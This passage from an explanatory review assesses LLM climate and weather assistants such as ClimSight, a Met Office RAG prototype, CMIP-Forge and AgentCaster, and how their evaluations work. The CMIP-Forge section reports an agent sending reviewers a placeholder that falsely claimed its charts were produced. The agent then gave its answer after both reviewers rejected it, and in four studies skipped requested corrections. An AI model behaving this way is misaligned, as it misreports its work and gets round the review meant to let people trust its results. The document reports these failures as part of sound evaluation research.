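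If no calculation supports a claim and the answer is still useful without it, the system can withhold just that claim. Suppose the agent adds that rainfall decreases "because storms pass further north", but nobody has analyzed the storms. The engineer loses very little if the system deletes those words. If recomputing the main figure gives a different result, the system should withhold the whole answer and explain why, for example with "Two calculations of the rainfall change gave different results, so I can't give you a figure yet."

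Withholding an answer can be dangerous in an emergency. If a checker blocks an assistant's summary of a flood warning, the assistant should show the official warning word for word instead of showing nothing.

Other cases need a person. Two defensible methods may give results with opposite signs, or nobody may have documented whether two datasets are comparable. Kuznetsov and colleagues think an agent should then stop and ask the people responsible for the data, and that better documentation should make such stops rare. The need for review also depends on the stakes. A gardener choosing shrubs can accept an error in one answer out of ten, but a town about to spend millions on drains can afford to have a hydrologist spend an hour checking the answer. The hydrologist should receive the disputed claim, the data behind it and the test it failed, because it is easy to miss the error in a polished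 answer that is mostly right.

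## Complete weather and climate assistants tested by experts

Suppose an assistant has to find the right data, compute the result, choose which findings to report and word them correctly. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, all four succeed in about 66 percent of answers (0.9⁴). An engineer using the assistant sees only the finished answer, so developers have to test that as well as the individual steps.

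Nobody can check a climate assistant's answer about summer rain in the 2050s against the actual weather for decades, whereas a tornado forecast can be checked within a day. Developers therefore rely on judgments from language models and specialists, which do not always agree.

### How ClimSight answers a question about one place

ClimSight, the source of the longitude and species errors described earlier, is free software from the Alfred Wegener Institute, a German center for polar and marine research. Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming climate services with LLMs and multi-source data integration*, describe how it works:

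1. The user enters a question and the coordinates of a place. The software looks up the address and whether the point is on land.
2. A language model checks that the question is about climate and a decision that depends on it.
3. Programs collect data on the place, including its soil, elevation, land use, past disasters and projected climate.
4. Other modules search IPCC reports and similar documents for relevant passages.
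5. An agent looks up what the user's plan requires, such as the temperatures a crop can stand, and compares this with the projections.
6. A language model combines everything into a report.

The question in the published example is about the risks and benefits of climate change for growing wheat near Marrakech. Generating the answer with GPT-4o took 41 seconds and cost about 8 cents. The answer warns of heat stress because the average August temperature rises from 35.1 degrees Celsius in the 2020s to 36.8 in the 2040s. It describes these temperatures with the word "approach" in relation to wheat's absolute maximum of 27 degrees, but they exceed that maximum by at least 8 degrees.

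The larger problem is that the answer relies on August temperatures, which do not affect Moroccan wheat because farmers sow it in autumn and harvest it by early summer. The argument would fail even if every number matched the data. Heat may well threaten wheat there in spring, but the answer gives no spring temperatures.

Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues also had a stronger model, o1-preview, write the final report for the same question, and found the result more thorough. The report also used the August temperatures, and added that February rainfall would drop from 8.4 millimeters in the 2020s to 0.16 in the 2040s. It warned of less rain in the planting season, but December, the only month it described as getting wetter, is close to sowing time. The rainfall figures are ten-year averages from one climate model, so chance could explain much of the change. Readers can't tell whether it does,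 because this version of ClimSight gives no measure of uncertainty, as its developers acknowledge.

### A test that used ClimSight's own answers

Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues evaluated the system by comparing its answers to 30 questions with reference answers. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, accuracy, relevance and clarity.

| System | Completeness | Accuracy | Average of all four |
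|---|---|---|---|
| ClimSight with o1-mini | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| ClimSight with GPT-4o | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| ClimSight with GPT-4o, without the agent in step 5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| ClimSight with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

ClimSight's data raised GPT-4o's average from 3.0 to 3.8. That gap is too large to be chance, but the design of the test probably explains part of it. The o1 model wrote the reference answers using ClimSight, and the developers checked them. A system with the same data can reproduce those answers, while a model without the data loses points even if its advice is sound. The developers had also tuned the system on the 30 questions.

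A judge comparing two answers would find it hard to detect a mistake they share. Both versions of the wheat answer rely on August temperatures, so the judge would have no reason to object to using them. The accuracy score does not show whether the numbers are right either, because the paper describes checking individual values as an unsolved problem.

The test had no criterion for uncertainty. Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues say that answers from GPT-4o alone included vague statements, such as a warming of 1 to 5 degrees, that are of little use. But a range that wide may sometimes reflect the real uncertainty, and reference answers made from data without spread would tend to favor answers that give a single figure.

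*Integrating Large Language Models into Climate and Geoscientific Data Workflows* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of ClimSight, in which agents write their own analysis code, inspect the resulting charts and correct errors until the results are reliable. The conference abstract reports no test results. As in the river trial, such repairs may hide errors, so the new version needs its own evaluation.

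### What XCLIM-AI adds

*Augmenting Large Language Models with Climate Indicator Computation for Next-Generation Climate Services* (Grassi, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-designed comparison. It presents XCLIM-AI, an agent that computes more than 200 standard climate indicators, such as the length of droughts. The language model interprets the question and explains the result, while the xclim library does the calculation. The data come from HighResMIP, the high-resolution part of CMIP6.

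Grassi and colleagues compared four systems: a language model on its own, XCLIM-AI, ClimSight, and ClimSight with XCLIM-AI built in. A language model and human experts scored the answers on relevance, credibility, uncertainty communication and actionability (whether a user could act on the answer). The experts did not know which system wrote each answer.

The systems with added data or tools did better than the plain model. The largest gains were in actionability and uncertainty, and they appeared when the system could compute indicators and used them properly. Giving the model more background information did not automatically make its answers more credible.

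The abstract doesn't give the scores, the number of questions or the number of experts, so uncertainty communication could have improved from 1 to 2 out of 5 or from 3 to 5. An improvement is plausible, because a system that computes an indicator for several models has a spread to report, while the 2025 version of ClimSight had none. However, HighResMIP's standard projections end in 2050 and follow a single high-emissions scenario, so the engineer can't use them to see how much depends on emissions.

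What the judges rewarded also matters, but the abstract by Grassi and colleagues does not include their scoring instructions. Two other projects show what such instructions can look like. *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) has a language model give 0 points to an answer that treats its findings as certain, 1 point if it mentions uncertainty in passing, and 2 if it builds uncertainty into the analysis and offers strategies that allow for it. *S2SServiceBench* (2026), a test based on forecasts for the coming weeks and months, gives its top mark only to answers that adjust their advice to the level of confidence and include plans for surprises.

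Neither description requires the stated uncertainty to be correct. Consider two answers about the town's rainfall:

> There is a 70 percent chance of drier summers, so choose a drain that can cope with either outcome.

> Seven of ten climate models project less summer rain and three project more, with changes from 28 percent less to 11 percent more.

Under the first set of instructions, the first answer could earn 2 points for its strategy, even though nobody has calculated the 70 percent chance. The second is faithful to the data but might earn only 1 because it gives no advice. A system can therefore improve its uncertainty score by giving more advice while its probabilities stay wrong. Judges would need the ensemble data to notice that the probabilities are wrong.

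### An assistant for the UK's climate projections

Unusually, specialists have already turned some of the ensembles in the UK's 2018 climate projections into probabilities. An assistant that explains the projections could therefore give an engineer a real probability instead of a count of models. The projections' data portal has more than 11,000 registered users, and a helpdesk answers their questions.

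*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation to Communicate UK Climate Change Information* (Biswas, Chahout and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built to take over some of the helpdesk's work. The prototype searches 85 reports, guides and fact sheets, not the projection data itself, and GPT-3.5 writes an answer from the passages it finds.

The team tested 14 ways of searching, using 250 artificial questions and 50 real ones from the helpdesk. The simplest retrieved the 5 or 10 passages most similar to the question. Later versions first narrowed the search to the most relevant documents, then retrieved whole sections and ranked them again. The last versions also searched using several rewordings of the question.

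Three automatic measures compared them. Faithfulness is the extent to which an answer rests on the retrieved text, and relevance is how well it addresses the question. Coverage is the share of names, keywords and numbers in the retrieved text that also appear in the answer, which is much cruder than the share of important findings. These are three of the versions, with GPT-3.5 alone for comparison:

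| Version | Faithfulness | Relevance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search, ten paragraphs | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Narrowed search, whole sections, second ranking | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| The same with three rewordings | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | – | – | 0.26 |

The difference in coverage is weak evidence that the documents helped. The score for GPT-3.5 alone uses a different reference text, so the two figures may not be comparable. An answer that copied every retrieved passage would have perfect coverage, while a good short answer would score low. Using GPT-3.5 both with and without the documents was a fair way to test the search, but GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the result doesn't show how the assistant would compare with a current model.

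A high faithfulness score does not rule out a wrong answer, because the search may have found the wrong passage.

Ten specialists from the Met Office, the UK's weather service, then rated answers from the last two versions. They saw four real helpdesk questions, each with the original human reply beside the assistant's. On average, they agreed that the answers were relevant, understandable, specific, comprehensive and authoritative, though they rated comprehensiveness lowest.

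Seven of the ten experts preferred the version with rewordings, although it had scored lower on all three automatic measures. The sample is small, but a team relying on those measures would have chosen the other version.

Each expert also used the preferred version for a realistic task. Broad questions worked better than specific ones, and one expert complained that the assistant had "just a headline message" instead of the underlying data. The engineer's question about one town is a specific one. Biswas and colleagues found that answers were usually correct but sometimes incomplete, because the search missed a passage or the model omitted part of what it received. The assistant also lost the earlier parts of long conversations.

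Although the projections come with probabilities, none of the measures or ratings dealt with uncertainty. An answer that gave only the middle value of a range of projected rainfall could have scored well on all of them.

In *Climate Service Recipes*, some of the same researchers (Abele, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead use language models to write the workflow for producing climate information. They report that users trust these workflows more than a general chatbot's answers because the workflows are easier to trace. A specialist could check such a workflow before anyone runs it, but the engineer would still need someone to explain the result.

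### CMIP-Forge and its two reviewers

CMIP-Forge combines more of the remedies from earlier sections than the other assistants do. Besides the dataset search, code checks and tested functions already described, it has a library of 6,581 papers on CMIP6, which the agent can search for suitable methods and a climate model's known faults before it writes any code. Pantiukhin and colleagues tried it on seven research questions in 2026 and published the logs, which include its failures.

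When an analysis is finished, the agent is supposed to send the code, the charts and a summary of the computed values to two language models for review, Claude Opus and a GPT model. The reviewers come from different companies because two copies of one model would miss the same errors. Each reviewer can accept the work, ask for changes or reject it.

The clearest success involved the ranking mentioned earlier that penalized climate models for the timing of their El Niños. After the reviewers objected, the agent corrected the ranking and chose a different set of models. The paper points out a weakness in the new set. Two of its three models reproduced the size of El Niño's swings almost exactly, but their swings leaned toward cold extremes, while the real ones lean toward warm extremes.

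In five of the seven studies, however, the agent did not complete the review:

- In four, a reviewer asked for changes to the code. The agent acknowledged the request but never sent the corrected code back.
- In the fifth, on rainfall, the agent sent the reviewers a placeholder with a comment claiming that the program had produced the charts successfully. Both reviewers rejected it, and the agent gave its final answer anyway.

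The rainfall results came from a real analysis earlier in the session, so the placeholder did not make them wrong. But the reviewers never saw the code behind them. A program that blocks the answer until both reviewers accept it would prevent this and would be much simpler than the reviewers.

One of the unfinished reviews was of a study with a sorting error that one line of code could have caught. The agent was supposed to select the five models that best matched past global temperatures, but it included the seventh-ranked model and left out the fifth. It then used that set to estimate when warming would pass 1.5 and 2 degrees.

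Review can also make a correct analysis wrong. Pantiukhin and colleagues found that when both reviewers raised the same false objection, the agent changed correct code. Instructing it to reject criticism that contradicted the computed values did not reliably help. They suggest requiring reviewers to supply evidence, such as a calculated check value, and having a third agent settle disputes by running small experiments. They have not yet built these safeguards.

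CMIP-Forge handled uncertainty better than ClimSight did, though sometimes only when asked. In a study of Mediterranean summers under high emissions, it warned that differences between regions were unreliable. Average warming differed by only about 0.4 degrees between regions, while the models' projections for Greece and Turkey ranged from about 4.6 to 6.7 degrees. The agent added this warning after the user explicitly told it to check, which a town engineer would probably not know to do.

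Another study projected rainfall in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Three models gave an average increase of 39 percent, with individual changes ranging from a decrease of 0.02 millimeters a day to an increase of 0.56. Pantiukhin and colleagues rightly say that the average alone would mislead. But they conclude that the projections differ on whether the region will get wetter or drier, which overstates the conflict because a decrease of 0.02 millimeters a day is close to no change. It would be more accurate to say that the projections range from almost no change to a large increase.

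CMIP-Forge's developers examined these seven case studies themselves. The cases show how the review can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often the system's answers are right.

### Agents against official tornado forecasts

Weather forecasts allow a more objective test. In *AgentCaster*, Chen (2025) had language models forecast tornadoes in the United States for 40 days in March and April 2025. Each day, the agents could request any of 3,625 maps from a weather model, along with vertical profiles of the atmosphere at chosen places. They then drew areas with tornado risks from 2 to 60 percent. Chen scored these forecasts and the Storm Prediction Center's official ones against a risk map calculated from later tornado reports.

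For each level of risk, the score divides the area where forecast and outcome overlap by the total area covered by either. Two areas of equal size that overlap by half score only 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent, so even a useful forecast gets a low mark. On a day with no significant risk, a forecaster gets full marks for predicting none and zero otherwise. These are some of the results:

| Forecaster | Score | Days with a valid forecast | Average error in the center of risk |
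|---|---|---|---|
| Storm Prediction Center | 18.3% | 40 | 182 km |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 8.5% | 39 | 358 km |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 7.2% | 36 | 417 km |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 6.3% | 31 | 398 km |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.5% | 30 | 449 km |
| o3 | 3.3% | 40 | 478 km |

No agent performed nearly as well as the official forecasters, who probably had more information, since the agents saw only a single run of one weather model. The agents mostly exaggerated the risk. On the 22 days with no significant risk, the official forecasters predicted significant risk on 11, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 16, and o3 on all 22, so people would soon learn to ignore o3's warnings.

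GPT-5's score fell as it reasoned for longer, but it also returned fewer valid forecasts. The score weights days in proportion to their risk, so three outbreak days made up about 44 percent of the total weight. Losing or misplacing one could change a score considerably. On one of those days, the best agent almost matched the official forecast, with 9.45 percent against 9.51 percent.

All these models are old, and current ones might do much better. A newer test, *SynopticBench* (2026), has models write forecast discussions like those US meteorologists publish. Its results can depend heavily on the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on four measures of similarity to the official text but first when a language model judged the quality. A baseline made from real discussions by the same weather station scored highest on one similarity measure, probably because it matched the station's style. An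 assistant meant to inform the public needs to be tested on whether the weather it describes is correct.

AgentCaster's agents also have to do more than the engineer's assistant, because they must judge the risk themselves. The assistant can pass on an official forecast where one exists, and AgentCaster's results are a good reason to do so.

### Before a public release

The Met Office was still evaluating the UK prototype internally when Biswas and colleagues described it in July 2025. They planned a review by a wider group, including ethics and governance checks, before any public release.

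Kuznetsov and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue of incidents, propose a stricter procedure for data centers. An institution would begin with one common task for which a named scientist has worked out the right answer. It would then measure how often the assistant gives a wrong but plausible result, and extend the service to other data only if that rate stays below an agreed limit. The published evaluations of ClimSight, the UK assistant and CMIP-Forge do not report this rate. A weather service could publish the rate next to the assistant so that users know how often to expect such errors.

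Experts who rate finished answers are not well placed to measure how often an assistant makes errors. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model looked for methodological errors that researchers had planted in automated studies. Its accuracy was 55 percent when it saw only the finished paper and 82 percent when it also had the code and logs. Human experts may also do better with code and logs, but the Met Office panel judged the UK assistant by its answers.

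The largest gap is that neither evaluation tested whether nonexperts, the intended readers, understood the answers correctly. The Met Office specialists agreed that the UK assistant's answers were understandable, but they already knew the subject. They could fill in a missing scenario or recognize a range without noticing that the text had left something out. Biswas and colleagues want to include a wider range of users next, and the ClimSight team says its system needs studies with people in farming, urban planning and policy.

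Such studies would also find errors that climate specialists miss, because nonexperts often know a great deal about the decision they face. A wheat farmer near Marrakech might misread a probability, but would see at once that the August temperature is irrelevant to the crop.
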